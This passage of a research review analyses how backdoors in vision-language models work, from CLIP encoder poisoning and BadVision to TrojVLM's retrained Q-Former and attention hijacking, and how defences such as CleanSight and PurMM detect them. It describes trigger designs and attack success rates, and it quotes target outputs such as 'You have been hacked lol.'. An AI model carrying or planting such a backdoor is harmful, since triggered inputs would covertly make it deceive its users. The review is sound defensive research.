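| Layer 20, head 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Layer 22, head 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Layer 23, head 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Layer 23, head 6 | 4 | 5 |

This fits the finding that some heads in the last layer change while others don't. But if the trigger moved the features towards the target's meaning, we might expect the new labels to include the target or something related to it. In the backdoored classifier, the labels for head 1 of layer 23 changed from armchair, candlestick, exhaust hood, mountain and muzzle to canopy, hill, manhole, mouse and neck. The new labels don't clearly suggest any one CIFAR-10 class. The target may appear only when the contributions of many heads are added together, which a table of separate heads can't show.

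TextSpan's descriptions of the heads may also be unreliable. Hu and colleagues trained the classifiers on class labels, not captions, so the heads' outputs may have drifted from the text vectors that TextSpan uses to describe them. They also conclude that the changes are concentrated in the deeper layers, but the table doesn't allow a comparison with earlier layers, because all four of its heads come from the last four of the encoder's 24.

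### From a poisoned encoder to a caption

It was not obvious that a CLIP backdoor would survive inside a VLM. CLIP compares captions with one vector for the whole image, while LLaVA-1.5 uses the 576 patch vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer. A change confined to the last layer, where He et al. found most of the affected heads, would therefore never reach the language model.

Zhang, He and colleagues tested the transfer by giving LLaVA-1.5 13B a backdoored CLIP encoder and asking it to caption photographs. The model named the target class in 95.12% of its captions for triggered images. After the repair, which changed only the encoder, it named the target class in none of them. Evidently, enough of the backdoor reaches the patch vectors to affect the captions.

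General damage to the model's vision is unlikely to fully explain why the repair removed the target word. The repaired model's captions for clean images did get worse, falling from 6.22 to 4.51 on BLEU, which measures overlap with captions written by people. But CleanCLIP, a rival defence, lowered the score further, to 4.32, and still left the target in 23.03% of captions. The test counted any caption that included the class name, so it doesn't show whether the model described a coherent scene with a banana in it or just mentioned the word.

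*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for this view. Its attack, BadVision, trains the encoder to give every triggered image the features of one chosen picture, while leaving the features of clean images almost unchanged. The trigger is a faint noise pattern over the whole image. The attack doesn't use the rest of the VLM, so neither the adaptor nor the language model is trained on triggered images.

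With this encoder, LLaVA-1.5 described the chosen picture whenever it captioned a triggered image. In one example, it described a photograph of a bus as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa. The encoder also had a 100% ASR in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, without further training. Questions about triggered images produced the same confusion, with accuracy of 54% on two-option questions, which is near chance, and 14.73% on open-ended ones. These results are roughly what we would expect if the language model received an accurate account of the wrong picture.

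Liu and Zhang also compared BadVision with two weaker ways of pushing features towards the target. One adds optimised noise to images and leaves the encoder unchanged. The other, BadEncoder, trains the encoder with a visible white square as the trigger. Similarity in the table is the average cosine similarity between the features of triggered images and those of the chosen picture. The ASR is the share of captions that described that picture's main subject. All the images come from COCO, a standard captioning dataset. EVA is a different encoder, which MiniGPT-4 uses.

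| Encoder and attack | Similarity to chosen picture | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no attack | 0.286 | – |
| CLIP, noise only | 0.548 | 21% |
| CLIP, BadEncoder | 0.588 | 2% |
| CLIP, BadVision | 0.850 | 100% |
| EVA, no attack | 0.506 | – |
| EVA, noise only | 0.542 | 3% |
| EVA, BadEncoder | 0.722 | 99% |
| EVA, BadVision | 0.759 | 99% |

Moving features part of the way towards the target has little effect. Similarity alone doesn't predict the caption either. BadEncoder on CLIP brought features closer to those of the chosen picture than the noise did, but it succeeded far less often. Its training had damaged the encoder so badly that features for clean images had a similarity of only 0.550 to the originals, and LLaVA described the bus as a large dark area. Similarity values also aren't comparable between encoders. In EVA, similarity is already 0.506 without an attack, so any two pictures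 seem to have fairly similar features.

One of Liu and Zhang's results appears to contradict the captioning experiment with the backdoored CLIP encoder, but the two are probably compatible. When Liu and Zhang poisoned CLIP with captions in the usual way, the features of triggered images moved towards a chosen target picture by at most about 0.03. They concluded that this kind of poisoning can't control what a VLM describes in detail. Zhang, He and colleagues, however, got the target word into 95% of captions. Both results can hold because features can indicate a banana in many ways without matching one particular photograph of a banana. Poisoned captions can specify the object, and BadVision specifies the scene around it as well.

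### When other systems use the same encoder

If the link is in the image encoder, it should survive when someone builds a different system on top of it. Xiang and colleagues tested this on five published CLIP backdoors. They reproduced each one, froze the model and changed only how a system used its output. When they trained a new classifier on the frozen image features, the three backdoors they had traced to the image encoder still succeeded at rates above 0.999. In image–text retrieval, where a system ranks candidates by how well pictures and captions match, the same three models scored 0.0001.

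Xiang and colleagues conclude that a high success rate on the attack's own test isn't enough to judge the risk in other uses. That is sound advice for anyone reusing a model, but the near-zero score is puzzling as evidence about mechanism. The three backdoors succeeded almost every time in ordinary CLIP classification, which also compares the picture with captions, so the triggered images clearly still matched the target caption.

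Zhang, He and colleagues got a very different result when they tested retrieval. They put one triggered image among the candidates and searched with captions of the target class. The image appeared in the top ten for 74.67% of the captions. The audit's score therefore probably depends on where the trigger enters its retrieval task and on what counts as success. The score does not show that the link had disappeared from the encoder.

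The audit used one small CLIP model, mainly on CIFAR-10, and did not include captioning. A VLM is more like the new classifier than a retrieval system, because it also passes image features to a separately trained network. The audit's most relevant result for VLMs is therefore the one in which the backdoors survived.

### Concepts and exact wording

The targets in these experiments are all things a camera could capture, such as a banana, a cat or a painting. Other backdoors produce text that describes nothing a photograph could show, such as "You have been hacked lol." or the arbitrary sentences among TrojVLM's targets. A web address is even harder to produce from image features, because they would have to lead the language model to an exact string of characters. CLIP's text encoder can turn a web address into a vector, but it is trained to match text to pictures, not to preserve spelling,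 and LLaVA doesn't use the text encoder.

Liu and Zhang make a similar distinction between attacks. Their attack makes a VLM give free-form answers about a false scene, while the attacks on adaptors and language models that they compare it to mostly insert a fixed text.

Even for ordinary concepts, poisoned captions may not give an image the target's full meaning. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* reports that triggered images match the exact target caption but stay far from paraphrases of it, whereas a clean picture of the target would match both. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* likewise reports that the features of triggered images are insensitive to changes in the text that describes a class. Huang and colleagues were able to detect poisoned examples with standard outlier detectors, which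 look for points in unusually sparse surroundings. These findings suggest that the trigger moves an image close to one caption without placing it among real pictures of the target. The objection is weaker for BadVision, which aims at the features of a real picture.

*BackdoorVLM* nevertheless shows that training the encoder alone can make a VLM write a fixed refusal. Fine-tuning a VLM on its written answers can adjust the encoder towards any features that make the frozen language model write the required words, even if those features don't resemble a real picture. Such features would work like the soft prompts that a Q-Former supplies. This supports the view that the link is made in the encoder, but it weakens the claim that the language model simply describes what it receives. A refusal is also an easy target, because language models already write refusals without a backdoor.

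None of this can apply where the attacker froze the encoder, as in TrojVLM and the main CleanSight experiments.

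## The view that the link is carried by the visual tokens covering the trigger

TrojVLM left the image encoder frozen, so changes to the encoder can't explain why the model produces the target text. Lyu and colleagues, who presented the attack in 2024, argued that the link lies in the few visual tokens that cover the trigger. They found that the model can write the target text from those tokens alone, with the rest of the image blanked out.

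Theirs was the first attempt to explain such a link in a model that writes text about images. It consists of only two sets of heat maps and one ablation, and is now two years old.

### A scene and a trigger in 32 tokens

Lyu and colleagues began with BLIP-2 models that they had already fine-tuned on ordinary captions or questions, then trained the Q-Former again on a mixture of clean and triggered examples. Each triggered example had a 20-by-20-pixel trigger in the image, usually in the upper left corner, and the target text inserted at a random point in the correct caption or answer. The trigger covered about 0.3% of a captioning image (364 pixels wide) and 0.8% of a question-answering image (224 pixels wide). The target text was the word "banana", the sentence "i have successfully attacked this model, lol" or an invented web address.

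The table gives the results for the sentence. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, with more weight on rare phrases. The VQA score measures agreement with people's answers. For triggered images, both scores cover only the text that remains after the target text is removed.

| Dataset and score | Clean model, clean images | Backdoored model, clean images | Backdoored model, triggered images | ASR |
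|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k captions, CIDEr | 113.5 | 114.7 | 114.3 | 0.979 |
| Flickr30k captions, CIDEr | 95.1 | 96.6 | 99.4 | 0.996 |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 134.7 | 135.8 | 136.8 | 0.997 |
| OK-VQA answers, VQA score | 45.0 | 43.4 | 45.7 | 0.981 |
| VQAv2 answers, VQA score | 66.1 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 0.996 |

The other two target texts gave similar results, and the attack success rate was between 0.975 and 0.997 in every case. Apart from the target text, the model described triggered images about as well as clean ones, so the Q-Former's 32 outputs carried information about both the trigger and the scene.

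A local trigger may make this easier. In the same study's comparison on Flickr8k, BadNet, an older patch attack, kept a CIDEr score of 101.5 on triggered images. Blended, which mixes a pattern into the whole image, scored 4.5, although its ASR was 1.000. Perhaps a patch in one corner leaves most of the encoder's features available for describing the scene. But a pattern over the whole image may also obscure the scene, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

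The trigger's size mattered more than its position. The captioning ASR was 0.664 with a trigger 5 pixels wide, 0.831 at 10 pixels, 0.979 at 20 and 1.000 at 30. The encoder divides the image into patches 14 pixels wide, so a 5-pixel square in the corner fills only about an eighth of one patch, and a frozen encoder can't learn to represent it more strongly. Moving the 20-pixel trigger to another corner or to the centre kept the ASR at 0.979 or above. When Lyu and colleagues put the trigger at a random location in each image, the ASR was 0.981 for captions and 0.945 for answers. So the Q-Former can learn to respond to the trigger's appearance wherever it is, and the link doesn't depend on a fixed position in the encoder's output.

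### Heat maps of the encoder and the adaptor

Lyu and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights regions whose features raise an output score, to the encoder's last layer. They published one example, a question about a picture. On the triggered image, the backdoored model's map highlights the trigger as well as the regions needed for the answer. On a clean image, its map resembles that of a clean model. They drew the clean model's map on the triggered image, so the clean model apparently made little use of the trigger.

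Although this map is of the encoder, it is mainly informative about the Q-Former. The encoder was frozen, so it produces the same features for a given triggered image in the clean and backdoored models. Any difference between the two models' maps must come from the gradient of the output score, which passes back through the frozen language model and the retrained Q-Former before reaching the encoder. The map therefore suggests that the retrained Q-Former uses features that the encoder already produced but the clean model ignored.

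Lyu and colleagues don't specify which word's score they used, which complicates the comparison. Only the backdoored model writes target text, so its map may explain a word of that text while the clean model's map explains a word of the answer. The maps would then differ partly because they explain different words.

The second set of maps is for the adaptor's last layer, where the Q-Former produces its 32 outputs, and shows which part of the picture each output draws on. In a photograph of three plates of food, outputs 14, 23 and 29 each concentrate on one plate, while output 8 covers a broad area that includes the trigger. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the adaptor divides the scene into separate units and keeps the details of the trigger among them.

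The division of the plates is fairly clear in this example, but the evidence about the trigger is thin. Lyu and colleagues write in the figure caption that token 8 "captures the image trigger", but concede in the main text that the trigger is not a dominant signal there. An output that covers a broad area will often include a corner of the picture, with or without a backdoor. Seeing output 8 in a clean model would help, but they don't show it.

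The maps also can't show that output 8 carries the cue to the language model. Because the Q-Former's queries exchange information, one query may detect the trigger early and pass that information to others. Removing output 8 before it reaches the language model would be a direct test. If the target text disappeared, and removing other outputs didn't have this effect, that would be good evidence that output 8 alone carries the cue. Lyu and colleagues don't report this test.

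### Writing the target text from 1% of the tokens

The ablation is the strongest evidence for this view. Lyu and colleagues kept only the image tokens that contained the trigger, about 1% of the total, and set the rest to zero. The model still produced the target text, with an ASR of 0.96 for "banana", 0.97 for the sentence and 0.90 for the web address. They don't state which dataset or how many images these figures come from, so the small drops from the ordinary ASRs are hard to interpret.

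In one example they also describe, the model was left with only the trigger's tokens and wrote the target sentence, followed by "a man wearing a white shirt and black pants". With every token set to zero, it wrote only the description. That description can't have come from the picture, so it is apparently what the model writes by default when it receives no visual information. In this example, the trigger's tokens added only the target sentence, as far as we can see.

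In the ablation, a few tokens are enough to produce the target text in most cases, and the model doesn't need to recognise the rest of the scene. The backdoor is therefore unlikely to depend on hundreds of tokens together, even though the encoder mixes patches and could spread traces of the trigger that widely.

The view also requires these tokens to be necessary, not just sufficient, so removing them and keeping the other 99% should stop the target text. Lyu and colleagues don't report that experiment. The other tokens may also carry enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor, in which case the link would be redundant and not confined to the trigger's corner.

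The zeros are a further difficulty. Setting a token to zero erases its content but doesn't take it out of the calculation. Suppose that a query in the Q-Former gives the score $s_i$ to each token $i$ in the set $S$ that the researchers kept. All the zeroed tokens are identical, so each receives the same score $s_0$. If there are $n$ tokens altogether, the share of the query's attention that goes to the trigger's tokens is

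$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i \in S} e^{s_i} + (n - |S|)\, e^{s_0}}$$

If 672 of 676 tokens are zeroed and only the trigger's 4 remain, equal scores would give the trigger's tokens 0.6% of the attention. To get half of it, they would need scores about 5.1 higher than the others, since $\ln(672/4) \approx 5.1$. The zeroed tokens can therefore still absorb attention, but they no longer contribute different content from different parts of a scene, so any remaining signal may stand out more than it would in a real photograph.

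Setting every token to zero didn't produce the target text, which is some evidence that the unusual input isn't responsible. But this is a single example, and Lyu and colleagues give no ASR for that condition. They also don't report controls that keep the same few tokens from the clean copy of the image, or that keep 1% of the triggered image's tokens from somewhere away from the trigger.

Lyu's doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, doesn't include these controls. Its section on TrojVLM repeats the 2024 analysis almost word for word, with the same figures and no new experiment on how the trigger produces the text.

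### Before or after the Q-Former

The phrase "image tokens" could refer to the vectors that enter the Q-Former or to the ones that leave it. Lyu and colleagues don't explicitly say where they inserted the zeros, but their wording suggests that "image tokens" means the vectors that enter. They write that the adaptor transforms image tokens into 32 projection tokens, and their conference slides label the encoder's outputs "image tokens" and the adaptor's outputs "projected tokens".

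The token counts are consistent with this. The Q-Former has only 32 outputs, and 1% of 32 is less than one token, so it would be impossible to keep 1% of them. The encoder divides a captioning image 364 pixels wide into 676 patches, in 26 rows of 26. A 20-pixel square in the corner overlaps four of them, or 0.6%. An image 224 pixels wide has 256 patches, of which four are 1.6%.

So the ablation was almost certainly on the input side of the adaptor. The Q-Former still produced all 32 outputs from the few vectors that remained, and the language model received all 32, so the ablation does not show whether one output carried the cue or all of them carried part of it. It concerns only the encoder's tokens over the trigger, which strictly speaking are not visual tokens, because the language model never receives them.

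Zeroing the Q-Former's outputs would have tested a different step from the one Lyu and colleagues tested, and evidence about one step doesn't apply to the other. If one of the 32 outputs were enough to produce the target text, that would show that a single vector at the language model's input can elicit a whole sentence, and it would identify the vector.

The distinction matters much less in LLaVA-1.5, whose adaptor handles each patch separately, because zeroing a patch before or after the adaptor erases nearly the same information. In that model, visual tokens can literally cover the trigger. But TrojVLM doesn't test LLaVA, which it names as a model for future work. Lyu and colleagues repeated the attack on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, with ASRs between 0.956 and 0.986.

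### A cue or the words themselves

Even if a few tokens are enough to evoke the target sentence, the frozen encoder's tokens do not contain it, because they are the same in an unattacked model. The attack added the Q-Former's response to them, so Lyu and colleagues' heading is misleading if read literally.

The Q-Former's outputs are harder to interpret. They may carry only a cue that makes the first words of the target text likely, leaving the language model to complete the rest, or they may specify the wording in some detail, as a written prompt would.

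The language model was frozen, so training did not teach it that a certain signal stands for a certain sentence. This gives some reason to think the visual tokens carry more than a bare cue. A weak signal may be enough to produce "banana", but probably not the web address "www.attacksuccessfully.com". Few language models would guess "successfully" after "www.attack", so the visual tokens probably have to contribute to later pieces of the address as well as the first. The address had the lowest ASR in the ablation, which might mean that an exact string needs more visual information. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because the target sentence is longer and still reached 0.97.

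Researchers could measure this directly. Let $o_1, \dots, o_K$ be the tokens of the target text, $x$ a clean image, $x'$ the same image with the trigger and $q$ the question or prompt. For each step $k$, the backdoored model gives

$$\Delta_k = \log p(o_k \mid o_{<k}, x', q) - \log p(o_k \mid o_{<k}, x, q)$$

$\Delta_k$ measures how much the trigger helps the model predict token $k$ given the earlier tokens. If it is large at the first step and near zero afterwards, the trigger only cues the phrase, but if it stays large, the trigger also supplies the wording. We would also need to compare the results with those from the original Q-Former, because the retrained one might make the phrase easier to complete even on images without the trigger. Lyu and colleagues report only whether the whole phrase appeared.

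Their examples do show that the language model helps determine when the target text appears. Asked which two items an athlete was holding, the clean model answered "ski pole". The backdoored model wrote "ski", then the whole target sentence, then "pole". In captions, the target text can come after two words or near the middle. The visual tokens stay the same throughout the answer, so they can't by themselves determine when the target text starts and ends. The language model has to combine them with the words already generated, and after the target text it resumes the interrupted phrase.

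This control can fail. Lyu and colleagues trained TrojVLM with an added objective that rewards the model for predicting vectors that point in the same direction as those of the correct words. Without that objective, some outputs repeated the target text or contained phrases such as "eating a spoon". On Flickr8k, the CIDEr score on triggered images dropped by 2.3 to 5.9 points, while the attack success rate fell by at most 0.015. A Q-Former can therefore learn to elicit the target text reliably but still fit it badly into the rest of the answer. This is easier to explain if eliciting the text and placing it are partly separate tasks.

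### Detecting an object from a few channels

For the trigger's tokens to activate a backdoor, the adaptor must be able to detect the trigger in them. A recent result from robotics suggests that this may require little new learning. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its adaptor is a small three-layer network that passes visual tokens to a Llama language model. They ran the tests described here on the original model, with all its weights fixed.

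They used sparse linear probes, classifiers that may use only a limited number of channels (entries of the model's internal vectors). For each layer and each of three objects, they looked for the smallest number of channels a probe needed to tell whether the object was in the scene. A probe succeeded only if it passed a threshold both for scenes with the object and for scenes without it, so it couldn't succeed by always giving the same answer.

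In several layers of the adaptor and in the early layers of the language model, a few channels were enough to represent the presence of an object. Deeper layers generally needed more, and the pattern was the same for all three objects. An ordinary adaptor can thus represent an object's presence compactly without any attack. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect this easily read signal to the attacker's output, which is consistent with how quickly a Q-Former learns a small patch.

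Deeper layers may need more channels because the information spreads out as the language model combines the picture with the instruction, not because it disappears. That would make a trigger easiest to detect in the adaptor and the early layers, even if later layers have more influence on the output text.

It is unclear how far the result applies to TrojVLM. Zhao and colleagues probed for solid objects in a robot's workspace. Visual training teaches a model to represent objects like these, but not a faint patch of noise. OpenVLA-OFT's adaptor is also closer to LLaVA's than to a Q-Former, which compresses the whole picture into 32 vectors. Zhao and colleagues also counted channels, not tokens, so their result supports the idea of a compact visual cue but does not show that the cue stays in the tokens covering the object.

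## The view that the trigger works by taking over attention

A visual token that carries a clear cue for the trigger affects the answer only if other positions in the language model attend to it. On the third view, the backdoor works because the language model gives the trigger's tokens far more attention than it gives an ordinary patch, and this extra attention leads it to write the target text.

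Two teams arrived at this view while building defences, but they make different claims, either of which could be true without the other. Zhang and colleagues, who presented CleanSight, call the effect attention stealing and claim that the trigger's tokens draw attention away from the text of the prompt. Jiang, Liang and colleagues, in *PurMM* (2026), call it attention hijacking and claim that the trigger draws attention away from the rest of the image, so that the model neglects the objects and the scene.

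Zhang and colleagues also write that the trigger doesn't influence the answer through low-level visual patterns. Taken literally, this can't be right, because a triggered image differs from its clean copy only in its pixels. They observed that evening out the attention on the picture disables these backdoors, while distorting the pixels mostly doesn't. So a more modest version of the claim is that the pattern matters because of the attention it attracts.

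### Attention in backdoored text models

The idea comes from work on BERT, a text model often fine-tuned to classify sentences. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, trained many BERT models to classify reviews as positive or negative. Some had a backdoor activated by a certain character, word or phrase. The team looked for attention heads in which most positions gave their largest weight to the same token, and checked whether adding the trigger moved that focus to the trigger.

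In models trained on film reviews, the trigger often took over attention. At least one head switched its focus from an emotionally loaded word to the trigger in 79% of the backdoored models, compared with 10% of the clean models. For heads that had focused on punctuation or on BERT's special markers, the figures were 86% and 1%. Across data sets and types of head, the share of backdoored models with such a switch ranged from 74% to 93%, so the abstract of Lyu's thesis, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, slightly overstates this in describing trigger tokens that "consistently hijack attention".

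*Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) measured the attention weights directly. Averaged over all heads, trigger words received 0.125 of the attention in a backdoored model and 0.042 in a clean one. In the 1% of heads with the most concentrated attention, they received 0.890 in the backdoored model and 0.210 in the clean one. Other words in the same sentences received 0.077 in those heads, so even a clean model gave the trigger somewhat more attention, but most of the effect came from the backdoor.

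The shift in attention contributes to these backdoors but doesn't fully explain them. When the 2022 team switched off every head whose focus had moved, accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the data set. Before that, the backdoors had succeeded at least about 97% of the time, so most triggered reviews still got the wrong label.

The 2023 team tried the opposite and rewarded some heads during training for attending to the trigger. In a difficult setting with few poisoned examples, this raised the success rate of a rare-word trigger from 22% to 100%. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the rate rose only from 36% to 44%.

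Much of the attention that moved to the trigger may have been idle before, because it had been on punctuation and special markers, which are typical attention sinks. In the film-review models, an average of 13.9 of the heads that switched had focused on these tokens, compared with 4.9 on emotional words and 7.0 on other words.

*Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports a similar shift in a vision-language model with a text trigger. Attention concentrated on the start-of-text marker in the clean model and on the trigger in the backdoored model. The study suggests that this shift suppresses the meaning of the other words, but if the trigger drew its attention mainly from an attention sink, those words may have lost very little attention.

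### Measuring attention to the picture

Zhang and colleagues measure the balance between picture and prompt separately for each head. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the ratio is

$$S^{\ell,h} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{vis}} \alpha_{q,j}^{\ell,h}}{\sum_{j \in \text{prm}} \alpha_{q,j}^{\ell,h}}$$

Here $q$ is the latest position in the sequence, from which the model predicts the next token. The upper sum covers the visual tokens, the lower sum covers the tokens of the user's prompt, and neither includes the system prompt.

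CleanSight normally uses layers 10, 11 and 12 of the smaller LLaVA-1.5. With 32 heads per layer, that gives 96 ratios for an image and its prompt. To learn what is normal, it computes the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each ratio over 200 clean examples. For a new image with ratios $s_1, \dots, s_{96}$, it then computes

$$d(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{96}\left(\frac{s_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}$$

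Zhang and colleagues call this a whitened distance, although full whitening would also correct for correlations between heads. CleanSight flags an image if its distance is greater than that of 99% of the clean examples.

Keeping the heads separate makes a large change in one head easier to detect, as an invented example shows. Suppose one head's ratio averages 0.72 on clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a trigger raises it to 2.96, 11.2 standard deviations above the mean. A clean image typically has a distance of about 10, because each of the 96 terms averages about 1. This change alone raises the distance to about 15. If CleanSight first averaged the ratios over the layer's 32 heads, the same change would raise the average by only 0.07. In the actual experiments, separate ratios also distinguished triggered images from clean ones more reliably than averaged ratios did.

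On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, CleanSight flagged all the triggered images from three attacks and 2% to 5% of the clean ones. The triggers were a patch in the upper left corner, a cartoon blended faintly into the whole image, and an invisible pattern that differed from image to image.

These results show that triggered images produce abnormal attention, but not the direction of the change, because the distance squares each deviation and so counts unusually low ratios as much as unusually high ones. The evidence for a rise comes mainly from two published examples, one with a patch and one with a trigger over the whole image. In both, attention shifts from the prompt to the picture. In the patch example, the tokens covering the patch receive the most attention.

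It would also help to know how an unattacked model responds to the same triggered images. The BERT studies made the equivalent comparison with text, but Zhang and colleagues compare triggered and clean images only within backdoored models.

### What the softmax does by itself

Because attention weights add up to one, a fall in the prompt's share doesn't mean the model has become less responsive to the prompt.

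This example again uses invented numbers, for one head at one position. Each token's unnormalised weight is the exponential of its attention score, and the softmax divides that weight by the total for all tokens. If each of the 576 visual tokens has weight 1, the whole prompt has weight 800, and all other text has weight 624, the total is 2,000. The prompt then receives 40% of the attention, and the ratio of visual to prompt attention is $576/800 = 0.72$.

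If a trigger covers nine tokens and raises the weight of each from 1 to 200, the visual total becomes $567 + 1{,}800 = 2{,}367$, and the ratio becomes $2{,}367/800 \approx 2.96$. The total over all tokens rises to 3,791, so the prompt's share falls to 21%, even though its weight is still 800.

More generally, if the trigger adds $\Delta$ to a total of $Z$, the share of every other token shrinks by the same factor:

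$$\frac{Z}{Z + \Delta} = \frac{2{,}000}{3{,}791} \approx 0.53$$

The prompt, the system prompt and the untriggered patches each lose 47% of their attention, so the loss is not specific to the prompt. Normalisation alone is enough to produce this loss.

If the trigger specifically suppressed the prompt, the prompt would lose a larger proportion of its attention than the system prompt or the other patches would, but CleanSight's ratio can't detect this. If every visual token kept weight 1 and the prompt's weight fell from 800 to 195, the ratio would be 2.95, almost the same as before. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need the scores before normalisation, or at least the separate shares of the prompt and the system prompt.

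The system prompt also includes the start-of-text marker, which often receives a large share of the attention in language models. When the trigger draws attention away from other tokens, those with the largest share lose the most in absolute terms, so much of the trigger's gain may come from this attention sink. This would probably do the model little harm.

This calculation applies within a single layer. A large shift also changes the vector that position $q$ passes to the next layer, which changes the attention scores there. The prompt could therefore lose influence in later layers even if the first shift came entirely from normalisation.

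### Stealing from the prompt and hijacking the image

In the example with nine tokens, both teams' claims are true because the prompt and the rest of the picture both lose attention. The table shows that one can lose attention without the other. In the third row, a trigger over the whole image raises every visual token to 4.11. In the last row, the nine tokens rise to 56 while the other visual tokens fall to 0.127.

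| Case | Visual-to-prompt ratio | Prompt's share of all attention | Nine tokens' share of visual attention | Entropy of visual attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.72 | 40% | 1.6% | 6.36 |
| Nine tokens rise to 200 | 2.96 | 21% | 76% | 3.74 |
| All visual tokens rise to 4.11 | 2.96 | 21% | 1.6% | 6.36 |
| Nine tokens rise, other visual tokens fall | 0.72 | 40% | 87.5% | 3.09 |

A trigger that covers the whole image can reduce the attention given to the prompt without changing how attention is divided among the image patches. A local trigger could also receive most of the attention within the image while the prompt's share stays the same. Normalisation alone wouldn't cause this, because the scores of the other image patches would have to fall.

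The last column gives the entropy $H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is token $j$'s share of the attention on the picture. Entropy is lower when attention is more concentrated. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) uses it to find poisoned training examples, in a method called BYE. BYE averages each example's entropy over several selected layers and removes the examples in the low-entropy group. Averaging makes the result less likely to depend on one unusual attention map.

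*TCAP* (2026) points out the limits of this approach. Attention that falls on only $k$ tokens has an entropy of at most $\ln k$, which is 1.39 for the four tokens under a small patch. The paper argues that more complex triggers don't lower entropy much compared with a clean image. CleanSight nevertheless flagged every image with the blended cartoon. The shift of attention towards the image may therefore be more general than its concentration on one spot, although in the published example of a trigger over the whole image, some regions attract much more attention than others.

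Jiang and colleagues used only local triggers. Their standard trigger is a black square at the centre of the image, a sixteenth as wide as the image, and the target text is a refusal. Their attention maps show attention concentrating on the square while the main objects receive little. Because the maps cover only the image, they can't show whether the prompt also lost attention, or whether the objects lost more attention than they would from normalisation alone.

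### Which positions draw on the trigger

The teams also measure attention from different positions. CleanSight uses only the latest position, while the PurMM defence averages over the heads and then over all the positions that can draw on a visual token:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{T - j + 1}\sum_{i=j}^{T} \bar{A}_{i,j}$$

Here $\bar{A}_{i,j}$ is the head-averaged weight that position $i$ gives to visual token $j$, and $T$ is the length of the sequence. In LLaVA-1.5, nearly 300 visual tokens follow a trigger at the centre of the image, so with a short question, most of the positions in this average are other image patches. A high value could come mainly from later patches attending to the trigger, in which case it would be weak evidence that the question or the answer attends to it.

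CleanSight looks at the shift in attention at the last position, but Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that in clean LLaVA models, information from the image reaches the answer mainly through the question. A backdoor might open a direct route from the image to the last position. Alternatively, the trigger's tokens might attract attention from every text position, with the shift at the question mattering more than the one at the last position. CleanSight blocks suspicious tokens for all positions at once, so its success as a defence doesn't show which explanation is right.

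Neither team reports how much information the trigger's tokens contribute once the model attends to them. Applying Kang and colleagues' attention-sink measurement to a triggered image would show whether the trigger contributes more information as it receives more attention.

InstructBLIP uses a Q-Former, so no visual token corresponds to the trigger's location in the image. CleanSight also works on this model. If the attention view holds there, the tokens that attract attention must be Q-Former outputs that represent the trigger, wherever it appears.

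### Where in the network the shift occurs

Jiang and colleagues published attention maps for layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32. They concluded that attention is normal in shallow layers and taken over by the trigger in deep ones, which they call the hierarchical mechanism. The five maps show only roughly where the change begins, and all five come from a single illustration.

They looked at separate layers because the backdoored model performs about as well on clean images as it did before fine-tuning. They argue that it should do worse if fine-tuning simply strengthened attention to the trigger. But a clean image contains no trigger, so a stronger response to the trigger wouldn't affect it, and the stable performance doesn't need a layer-by-layer explanation. The pattern across layers would be more useful for explaining how a model with an insertion backdoor can still describe the rest of a triggered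 image. Its early layers could process the scene before the trigger takes over the attention.

The PurMM defence gives some indirect support for the pattern. In each layer, it picks out the group of visual tokens with the highest average attention. Limiting the final choice to tokens close to those picked out in the second half of the network helped the model recover its normal answers. Many of the tokens it picks out in the early layers apparently have nothing to do with the trigger.

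Zhang and colleagues tested many images at every layer and reported the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. With separate heads, it was nearly perfect in most layers, most reliably in layers 10 to 24. This is better evidence of how widespread the difference is than of where it starts, because small differences between layers mean little when most scores are nearly perfect. The AUROC also depends on how much the ratio varies among clean images. It could be lower in late layers because normal attention varies more there, even if the trigger still receives just as much attention.

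The paper is also inconsistent about which layers fuse picture and text. The main text gives layers 10 to 24, but the appendix gives about 10 to 14 and describes the layers after 15 as mostly text-only. If the appendix is right, abnormal attention continues well past the point where a clean model has combined picture and question. That would bring CleanSight's results closer to those of Jiang and colleagues, who found captured attention up to the last layer.

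*TCAP* also places the anomaly in the deeper layers, but describes it as growing disagreement among heads, with two distinct types of anomaly. Head-averaged maps like those behind PurMM can hide this disagreement. An average weight of 0.125 on the trigger could mean that every head gives it 0.125, or that one head in ten gives it 0.89 and the rest give it 0.04. In the BERT models, where the average was also 0.125, the standard deviation across heads was 0.172, so the weights were uneven. The shift in those models was also strongest in the last three of 12 layers.

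### Reading the cue and choosing the words

Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to find the layers at which the model's predictions shift towards the target text. They compared "Yes", the correct answer, with "You", the first word of "You have been hacked lol." On clean images, the predictions increasingly favoured "Yes" from layer 11 to the last layer. On triggered images, they gradually shifted from "Yes" to "You" in layers 24 to 32. The researchers conclude that triggers act mainly after the model has combined image and text, although elsewhere they say that the trigger acts on attention in the middle layers.

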